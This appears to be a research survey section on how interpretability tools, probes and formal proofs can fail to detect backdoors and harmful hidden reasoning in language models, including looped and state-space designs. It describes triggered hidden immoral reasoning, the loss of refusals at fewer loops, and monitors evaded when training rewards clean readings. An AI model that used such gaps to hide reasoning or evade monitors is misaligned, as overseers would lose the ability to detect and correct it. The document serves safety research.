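$\mathcal F$ is the class of functions the attacker can choose from. Its VC dimension measures how flexible the class is: it is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. $\Theta$ omits a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, the defender fails about once in a million games.

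The defender wins by training new functions on the suspect function's answers to random inputs. Few of these examples will show the backdoor, so the new functions mostly learn the original behaviour. If most of them disagree with the suspect function on the incoming input, the defender raises an alarm. This defence is fast when a fast learning algorithm exists for the class of functions.

But Christiano and colleagues also proved that no fast defence works for all Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) of polynomial size. The proof assumes that cryptographers can scramble programs so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. If that assumption holds, a fast general-purpose backdoor detector is impossible, even one that has the complete model and the input that activates the backdoor.

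For simpler functions, knowing the structure can give a defence that needs no learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and a backdoor changes its answer on only one random input in a trillion. The trigger must reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the altered one. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original less than 0.1 percent of the time, so a defender can flag every input that reaches one.

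Language models presumably lie between decision trees and arbitrary circuits. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a fast defence exists for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input length. One pass of an ordinary transformer falls within that open case, since it can solve only problems in TC⁰, but models with much longer hidden computation may fall outside it. More hidden depth could therefore make backdoors harder to catch and reasoning harder to read, though nobody has proved this for actual models.

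### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A proof about one particular network doesn't have to overcome any of these general limits. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses interpretability to prove how accurate a small transformer is. The transformer has a single layer with one attention head and no feed-forward part, and it is trained to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and their accuracy averaged 99.92 percent.

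There are only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. But each additional number in the list would multiply the input count by 64. The researchers looked for shorter proofs by first working out what the model does. It gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest number.

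This structure let them skip most inputs. For the list 3, 17, 40, 12, they had to check only lists made up of 40 (the largest number), 12 (the last number) and at most one of the others. If the model is right on all of those, a property of its attention guarantees that it is right on the original list. In shorter proofs, they replaced parts of the model with simple approximations and assumed the worst case for whatever the approximations left out.

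| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining errors | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs were shorter when researchers understood the model better, and the guarantee was stronger in models that the explanation described more accurately. This makes the proofs an unusually strict test of an explanation. Anything the explanation gets wrong or omits lowers the guaranteed accuracy, so a vague explanation can't score well by matching the model on convenient examples.

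The guarantees are much weaker as evidence of safety. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 percent leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the model could be wrong, and the proof doesn't identify them. They could easily include a few inputs affected by a backdoor, and only the proof that runs the model on every input rules that out.

Errors also accumulate. When the researchers approximated several of the model's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. This could be far worse in a deep model because if each layer can at worst double an error, 32 layers can multiply it by more than four billion, even if errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. They suggest that researchers may have to accept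 arguments about typical errors, which would no longer cover every input.

### Certifying a dictionary of features

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to certify the interpretation instead of the model's answers. They studied SAEs and transcoders, which they call interpretable replacement networks because researchers read features from them instead of from the model. Those features are useful to an auditor only if the replacement closely matches the model and doesn't change drastically when someone rewords a sentence.

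They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with several meanings in each one, and reworded the text before it. They made minor changes by replacing one word with a synonym, medium changes by replacing every content word, and major changes by having a language model rewrite the sentence. They recorded the activations from these versions at the chosen word and drew a box around them. Then they used an optimiser to search the box for the activation that changed the 20 strongest features most.

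The table gives the overlap between the original 20 features and the new ones, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the original 20 features are also in the new list.

| Model and replacement | Minor change, worst layer | Minor change, average layer | Major change, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
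| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The losses of 73 and 95 percent that Ladner and Althoff highlight come from the worst layer of the worst-performing dictionary, GPT-2's SAE. Most of the other dictionaries were considerably more stable under small changes.

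Even these figures probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary rewording, because the box contains many activations that no sentence may produce. In their main example, the input is a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and four of the top eight features at "culture" relate to biology. The permitted change was as small as replacing "someone" with "somebody". The optimiser found a point in the box where the biology features disappeared, but Ladner and Althoff didn't show that any actual sentence reaches that point.

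To certify a dictionary, they looked for a number $\delta$ such that, everywhere in the box, no coordinate of the SAE's reconstruction differs from the real activation by more than $\delta$:

$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the box}$$

For a transcoder, the comparison is with the output of the feed-forward layer. Nobody can test every point in a box, so the software pushes the whole box through the network and calculates a region that is certain to contain all the results. That region is usually too large. Suppose an activation is a number $h$ between −1 and 1, and an SAE rebuilds it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The reconstruction is always perfect, so the true error is 0. If the software tracks only the range of each term, it can guarantee only that the error is at most 2. If it also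 tracks roughly how each term depends on $h$, as Ladner and Althoff's method does, it can lower this bound to 0.5.

The SAE's certified error was small in GPT-2's first layers, below 1 at layer 1, but it rose with depth. The errors the optimiser found rose too, so loose bounds from the software can't fully explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 SAE with a penalty on the size of the calculated region. This cut the certified error by about 90 percent and the average number of active features from 74 to 14.

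Despite that improvement, the error remained large. The median certified error after retraining was about 50, while the boxes typically extended less than 1 from their centres. The gain also depended on the size of the boxes. When every box extended 0.01 in each direction, retraining made the median error almost three times worse, but with boxes ten times as large it lowered the error by 70 percent.

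After retraining, the software could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The others might stay too, since the calculation is conservative. They might also drop out because the model's behavior changed. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word on 21 percent of minor rewordings, and a faithful dictionary should reflect such changes. A low overlap therefore doesn't show whether the dictionary or the model is fragile. Comparing the overlap on sentences where the prediction changed with the overlap where it didn't would help to show which one is.

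The certificates cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff propose to join them by proving that every output of one block of the model falls inside the box already verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they can currently verify are about five times too small for this. Even a certified dictionary may lack a feature for the danger in question, in which case an auditor would not see it.

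### What a developer could claim about a new design

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model that loops its layers, and a regulator asks for proof that it contains no backdoor. The company can't claim that Rice's theorem rules out such a proof, because the model does a finite amount of work on each text. If the model contains ordinary feed-forward layers, the company can cite Adolfi and colleagues to say that no known fast method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuits in every network of that kind. But their work gives no reason to expect the search to succeed or fail on this particular model.

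The company has more reason for concern if an outside contractor trained the model. The theorem about querying applies to classifiers of any architecture, so good behaviour on any practical number of tests can't rule out a deliberate backdoor. No one has proved whether such a backdoor could also go undetected in a full inspection of a looped model's weights. The theorem of Christiano and colleagues doesn't rule out a detector that works on one company's architecture, because it concerns all polynomial-size circuits as a class.

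Neither set of positive results lets the company certify its model. Gross and colleagues relied on special properties of a one-layer transformer. Ladner and Althoff's method took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop for each sentence and layer, and the models had at most a few billion parameters. But their method doesn't depend on attention, and it may work better on some new designs than on an ordinary transformer.

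Suppose, for example, that a state space model keeps at most 90 percent of a number in its state at each step and adds or subtracts at most 1. If the number starts between −10 and 10, it can never leave that range, since $0.9 \times 10 + 1 = 10$. This calculation holds for a text of any length. Similarly, if researchers found a box of states that a looped block never moves the state out of, verifying the block once for that box would cover any number of passes. Finding such a box would be hard in the models of Sharma and Vu, where the state grew to a length of tens of thousands, and easier in designs that rescale the state after every pass. Nobody seems to have tried either approach on a large language model.

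Models that keep learning are the hardest to certify, because every certificate described here assumes fixed weights. The company would have to prove its claim for all the weights the model could reach during use, or repeat the proof after each update. A strict limit on how far the weights can move would at least give the proof a definite range to cover.

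## Which dangerous behaviours are likeliest to be missed?

Nobody can yet certify a large model, so developers depend on tools that may miss dangerous behaviour. In the designs described so far, this could plausibly happen in six ways. Experiments support some of these well, but others still rest mainly on argument.

| Possible miss | Tool that should catch it | Evidence so far | Check that would expose it |
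|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reasoning that ends before any readable output | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Shown in models of up to 9 billion parameters that researchers trained to do it | Probes at every hidden step, with a matched control |
| A concept held in a recurrent state | Probes and lenses on the residual stream | Shown for harmless concepts in small Mamba models | Reading the state and the residual stream together |
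| Unsafe behaviour at a loop count nobody audited | Safety tests at one loop count | Shown for refusals in models of up to 3.5 billion parameters | Tests at every loop count in use, and disclosure of the range |
| A goal or concept acquired after the audit | Probes and dictionaries fitted earlier | Shown for outdated probes, only argued for new goals | Repeated audits after updates |
| A concept with no human label or linear direction | SAEs and lenses | Nonlinear codes shown in tiny networks, the rest only argued | Labels based on what the model does |
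| A representation that shifts because training rewards a clean reading | Any monitor used in training | Shown in experiments on written reasoning and some probes | A monitor kept out of training |

A developer can lose a safeguard by lowering a model's loop count to save money, or by updating a model but keeping the old probe. Dangerous behaviours are probably most likely to be missed in cases like these, which don't require the model to be deceptive.

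### Reasoning that ends before the text begins

Chain-of-thought monitoring can miss harmful reasoning if a model reaches its answer before it writes anything, because the text may then contain no trace of that reasoning. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen in an ordinary transformer trained to do so, and activation patching located the hidden computation. The problem therefore doesn't require a new architecture, although designs that reason in hidden states can do more of their reasoning outside the text.

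In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to reason about everyday moral choices in continuous thoughts, as Coconut does. A trigger in the prompt was meant to switch the hidden reasoning to an immoral version while the visible output stayed moral. The output was moral 92 percent of the time with the trigger and 94 percent without it, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from the text and would turn to probes. A linear probe on the first thought distinguished the two conditions with 89.4 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell at every later thought, reaching 58.3 percent at the sixth and last. Guessing would give 50 percent, so an auditor who probed only the last thought would have learned very little.

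In this experiment, every harmful case in the probe's training and test data contained the trigger, and no harmless case did. The probe may therefore have detected leftover traces of the trigger, which would also be strongest just after the prompt. Testing the probe on a matched control model, which sees the same trigger in training but never changes its reasoning, could settle this. If the probe scored as well on that model, it would not be detecting harmful reasoning.

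The best position to probe also depends on the behaviour. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied 1-billion-parameter models that sometimes took their answer from a hint in the prompt. In these models, the activations at the answer were usually the best ones to probe. This is compatible with Ramjee's result, because a hint changes the answer, while Ramjee's trigger mostly left the output unchanged. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect should probe every position.

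### Concepts held in a recurrent state

Most interpretability work on Mamba reads the residual stream. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, also fitted the Jacobian lens to the recurrent state. In one test, Mamba-2 correctly named Canada as the country north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt doesn't mention "Seattle", but in one layer the lens on the recurrent state ranked it first from the end of "Needle" to the last word of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and returned only at the end. An auditor who sampled the residual stream at those words would have found no sign of "Seattle".

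In Mamba-2, the state lens did better than the residual lens on all six kinds of task with known intermediate concepts. In three other Mamba models, it did better on four or five. But the state doesn't hold everything. When the question was about the birthstone emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never reached the state lens's top 100. Combining the two readings usually worked best. On multi-step questions like the one about the Space Needle, Mamba-2's recovery score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 for the residual stream, 0.56 for the state and 0.68 for both.

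It is less clear whether the model uses what the lens finds in the state. Swapping a concept in both places at once gave the intended new answer to only 7 of 90 two-step questions, although Mamba-2 had answered only 25 of them correctly before the swap. The check also requires knowing where a model can store information. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 combines Mamba-2 layers with attention layers, so it can also keep information in the attention cache. Wang and Reid did not read that cache, so they describe their combined reading of Nemotron as incomplete.

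An auditor also can't simply move an ordinary probe to the state. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained a probe on the final state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that weren't, which gave it an accuracy of 69 percent. The states for different sentences pointed in almost the same direction, so the probe had little to distinguish them by. However, Wagh and Singh had first averaged the 16 numbers in each channel's state, which may have discarded the information the probe needed. Probes on the layer's output did better, though not very well.

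### Loop counts that nobody audited

So far, the clearest failure in looped models comes from running fewer loops, although the more obvious worry is that they could do something dangerous when they run for more loops than auditors tested. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) compared a 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ouro at its usual four loops and at two, a change a developer might make to cut costs.

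| | Four loops | Two loops |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems solved | 77.5% | 69.2% |
| Harmful requests the model helped with | 3.8% | 20.5% |

A developer who checked only the arithmetic would see a modest loss of quality. A linear probe wouldn't reveal the problem either. After one loop, the model had largely stopped acting on the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but the probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 after four loops.

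Two ordinary transformers failed in the opposite order. With two layers removed, one of them kept 63 percent of its arithmetic ability and 89 percent of the gap between how often it refused harmful and harmless requests. Experience with shortened transformers would therefore be a poor guide to looped models. Training can reduce the problem in looped models. After standard safety training, Huginn helped with 19.4 percent of harmful requests at four loops and 3.1 percent at 32. Varying the number of loops at random during that training kept the rate at or below 4 percent for every loop count from 1 to 32.

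The evidence on whether running more loops makes a model safer is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro gave fewer harmful responses as the number of loops rose, even at five to eight loops, beyond the four used in training. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, saw the same trend for plain harmful requests with up to four loops. Under adversarial prompts, however, unsafe responses sometimes became more common with more loops. In the larger Ouro model they peaked at three loops, so testing it only at four would miss the worst case.

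These studies are about refusals. A more serious possibility is that extra loops give a model a hidden ability to plan something harmful, but this is still only a hypothesis. Outside auditors can't test for it unless the developer discloses how many loops the model can run, and they don't know whether GPT-6 Astra loops at all.

### Goals acquired after the audit

An update can move the direction that a probe reads, and the probe then misses cases it used to catch. Duan checked whether this was specific to one training run or probe position. Separate fine-tuning runs caused similar losses, and probes that read the model's response lost at least as much as those that read the prompt. Retraining a probe usually fixes this, but only for properties that the developer can already label, so it doesn't help find a goal that the model has acquired since the last audit.

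Some agents can change without any update to their weights, so an auditor who checked only that the weights hadn't changed might wrongly conclude that an earlier audit still applied. *SEABench* (2026) tests agents that revise their own controller files, memory procedures and tools as they work through a series of tasks. It then switches off self-modification and gives the agent safety tests. A failure counts only if the agent's earlier changes helped to cause it and a matched agent that never modified itself doesn't show it. Auditors could use the same kind of control. But *SEABench* tests behaviour, so it doesn't settle whether interpretability tools would miss a goal acquired this way.

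### Concepts without a word or a direction

Barez and colleagues argue that describing a network in human terms, as researchers do with SAEs and lenses, always loses something. Researchers can't tell how much, because they would have to compare the description with the full computation, which they don't understand. A dangerous concept can be missed because an SAE's dictionary has no entry for it, or because someone gives its entry a harmless name.

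Even for very small networks, an explanation can look complete when it isn't. In 2023, researchers explained how networks learn group operations, which are simple algebraic rules for combining things such as rotations. In 2024, a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, a third team found that both were incomplete.

Ferreira and colleagues found information that a probe could detect but a translation didn't show. On commonsense questions, the logit lens turned their models' hidden thoughts into mostly unreadable fragments. One model came with a decoder trained to put its thoughts into words, but the decoder produced nearly the same empty phrase every time. A probe at the answer could still often detect when the model had relied on the hint. The researchers made the probe's labels by running each question with and without the hint and checking whether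 the answer changed, so they didn't have to name the concept involved. Such labels are the best available check for this kind of miss, but they work only if the behaviour sometimes appears during testing.

The recurrent networks that stored position as size show that linear tools can miss an encoding that a network relies on. Dangerous concepts that people have no words for are still hypothetical.

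Training can also cause a monitor to miss dangerous behaviour. A model rewarded for not triggering the monitor may learn to represent the same content in a form the monitor doesn't detect. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments in which written reasoning and some probes became less reliable under this kind of training. A developer can guard against this by keeping at least one monitor entirely out of training.

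### What does a silent probe prove?

A probe could start missing more harmful conversations without anyone noticing during routine monitoring. Suppose a developer monitors a million conversations, of which 200 are harmful. On the developer's transformer, the probe catches 95 percent of the harmful conversations (its recall) and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The developer then switches to a looped model and refits the probe. Its recall falls to 60 percent, but nobody measures it.

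| | Transformer | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 190 | 120 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 80 |
| False alarms | 9,998 | 9,998 |
| Total alarms | 10,188 | 10,118 |

Missed cases have risen eightfold, while total alarms have fallen by less than 1 percent. Random variation would be about as large, so the alarm count gives the developer no reason to suspect anything.

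Before release, the developer might run $n$ tests and hope for no alarms at all. If the model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of cases and the probe catches every one, the chance of seeing no alarm is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This falls to 5 percent when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. With 95 percent confidence, the developer can therefore say that $p$ is at most about $3/n$, or one in 1,000 after 3,000 silent tests. But if the probe's recall is $r$, alarms occur at a rate of only $rp$, and the limit becomes

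$$p \le \frac{3}{rn}$$

With a recall of 60 percent, the same 3,000 tests support a limit of only one in 600, and with 10 percent, only one in 100. With a recall of zero, like that of Wagh and Singh's probe for ungrammatical sentences, tests without a detection support no limit, however many are run.

The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. If the situations that trigger the behaviour are ten times as common in deployment as in the tests, the true limit is ten times higher. A backdoor triggered by next year's date may never appear in the tests, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them.

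A complete absence of alarms can be a sign that a probe has failed. A probe that flags 1 percent of harmless conversations should raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 tests. If it raises none, it has almost certainly stopped working as it did before.

Remeasuring recall needn't take much effort. Suppose the developer plants 20 known faults in the looped model. A probe with 95 percent recall would catch at least 17 of them about 98 percent of the time, while a probe with 60 percent recall would do so less than 2 percent of the time. Twenty faults are therefore enough to detect a drop that large, provided the planted faults resemble the real ones.

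### False confidence

Barez and colleagues divide the risks of mechanistic interpretability into four classes and estimate how soon each will matter.

| Class | What goes wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Incomplete or unfaithful analysis creates false confidence | Now |
| Operational | Tools fail silently in deployment | Near term |
| Adversarial | Attackers use the methods against a model | Now |
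| Opportunity cost | Interpretability takes resources from other safety work | Long term |

They suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious of these risks. In one of their examples, a team reports that it has completely removed a circuit for deception, but a backup pathway has since emerged. In another, a team examines 30 percent of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, but there is one in the other 70 percent. Suppose the team had initially put the chance of such a circuit at 10 percent, thought it equally likely to be anywhere in the computations, and was certain to recognise it if it was in the part they examined. Finding nothing should lower the team's estimate only to about 7 percent. In practice the team would be even less certain, because nobody knows how to measure what share of a model's computations an analysis has covered.

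The survey also warns about using descriptions to choose which features to examine. A safety team might examine the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, find nothing alarming and declare the model safer, even though features with harmless descriptions could still contribute to deception. An SAE might also reproduce the model's activations by a different method from the model's.

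To guard against this, Barez and colleagues want researchers to report how much they examined and to word negative results narrowly. For example, researchers who find no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10 percent of attribution scores should report only that, and not that the model has no such circuit. They also recommend adding behavioural tests, adversarial tests and, where possible, formal verification. These rules are sensible, but the safeguards should fail in different ways. At two loops, Ouro passed the arithmetic test, and a probe would still have recognised harmful requests. Only a test of how the model responded to those requests revealed the problem.

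The survey lists transfer beyond transformers as an open problem. It says the field's broad goals mostly don't depend on architecture, but almost all its leading examples involve transformers. Other designs may not all be harder to understand. Convolutional networks, which process images in small local patches, may have circuits that separate more naturally than those in transformers, although few large studies have checked. The four classes contain no separate entry for a change of architecture. In the invented example, switching to a looped model first causes an operational failure, when recall falls, and then an epistemic one, when the developer keeps trusting the probe.

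### Could hidden reasoning be easier to oversee?

One argument for latent reasoning is that it could help oversight. Written reasoning may not stay readable for long anyway. Developers train models on their outputs, and the same weights produce the reasoning, so training that changes how a model answers can also distort how it reasons in text. Hidden thoughts look much less like output, so this training may distort them less. A single vector that holds a whole thought might also be easier to interpret than a long run of distorted words that all influence one another. Tools that translate activations into text could then describe each thought, perhaps in more detail than a written chain of thought would.

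The argument's author thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that its main point is false. The author's biggest doubt is that one vector may hold several ideas at once, which could make the vector harder to read. Current latent reasoning models also use the same weights for thoughts and output, so the two are not fully separate. A hidden vector need not be a neat summary of a thought, either.

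Some of the evidence favours the argument. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered the expected steps for most correct arithmetic answers. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a design with its own decoder for turning thoughts into text. For about half of the questions, every expected intermediate result appeared in the right order. When the researchers changed a question so that an intermediate value should change, the decoded thoughts usually changed to match, and the answer followed them far more often than in the comparison models. This suggests that developers could design hidden reasoning to be readable. But a readable pattern isn't enough on its own, because Aswal and colleagues found that even untrained models with slots for thoughts show patterns that earlier work had credited to latent reasoning.

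Ferreira and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained models to rely on hints to varying degrees and measured how well a probe at the answer detected this reliance. The table gives the probe's approximate average AUROC on the kind of questions used to train it and on questions from another dataset. SIM-CoT is a version of CODI that also learns to match each hidden thought to a written step.

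| Model | Arithmetic, familiar | Arithmetic, new | Commonsense, familiar | Commonsense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On familiar questions, hidden reasoning was about as easy to monitor as written reasoning, and CODI's was easier to monitor on commonsense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the auditor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or hidden. But on new commonsense questions, the probes lost much more accuracy with the two hidden-reasoning models than with written reasoning, and for SIM-CoT they did little better than guessing. Matching hidden thoughts to written steps during training didn't prevent this.

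All these models had only 1 billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately taught them to use the hints, which always contained the right answer. Models like these can also often answer commonsense questions just as well without their hidden thoughts, so the weak results on those questions may provide little evidence about reasoning that a model needs.
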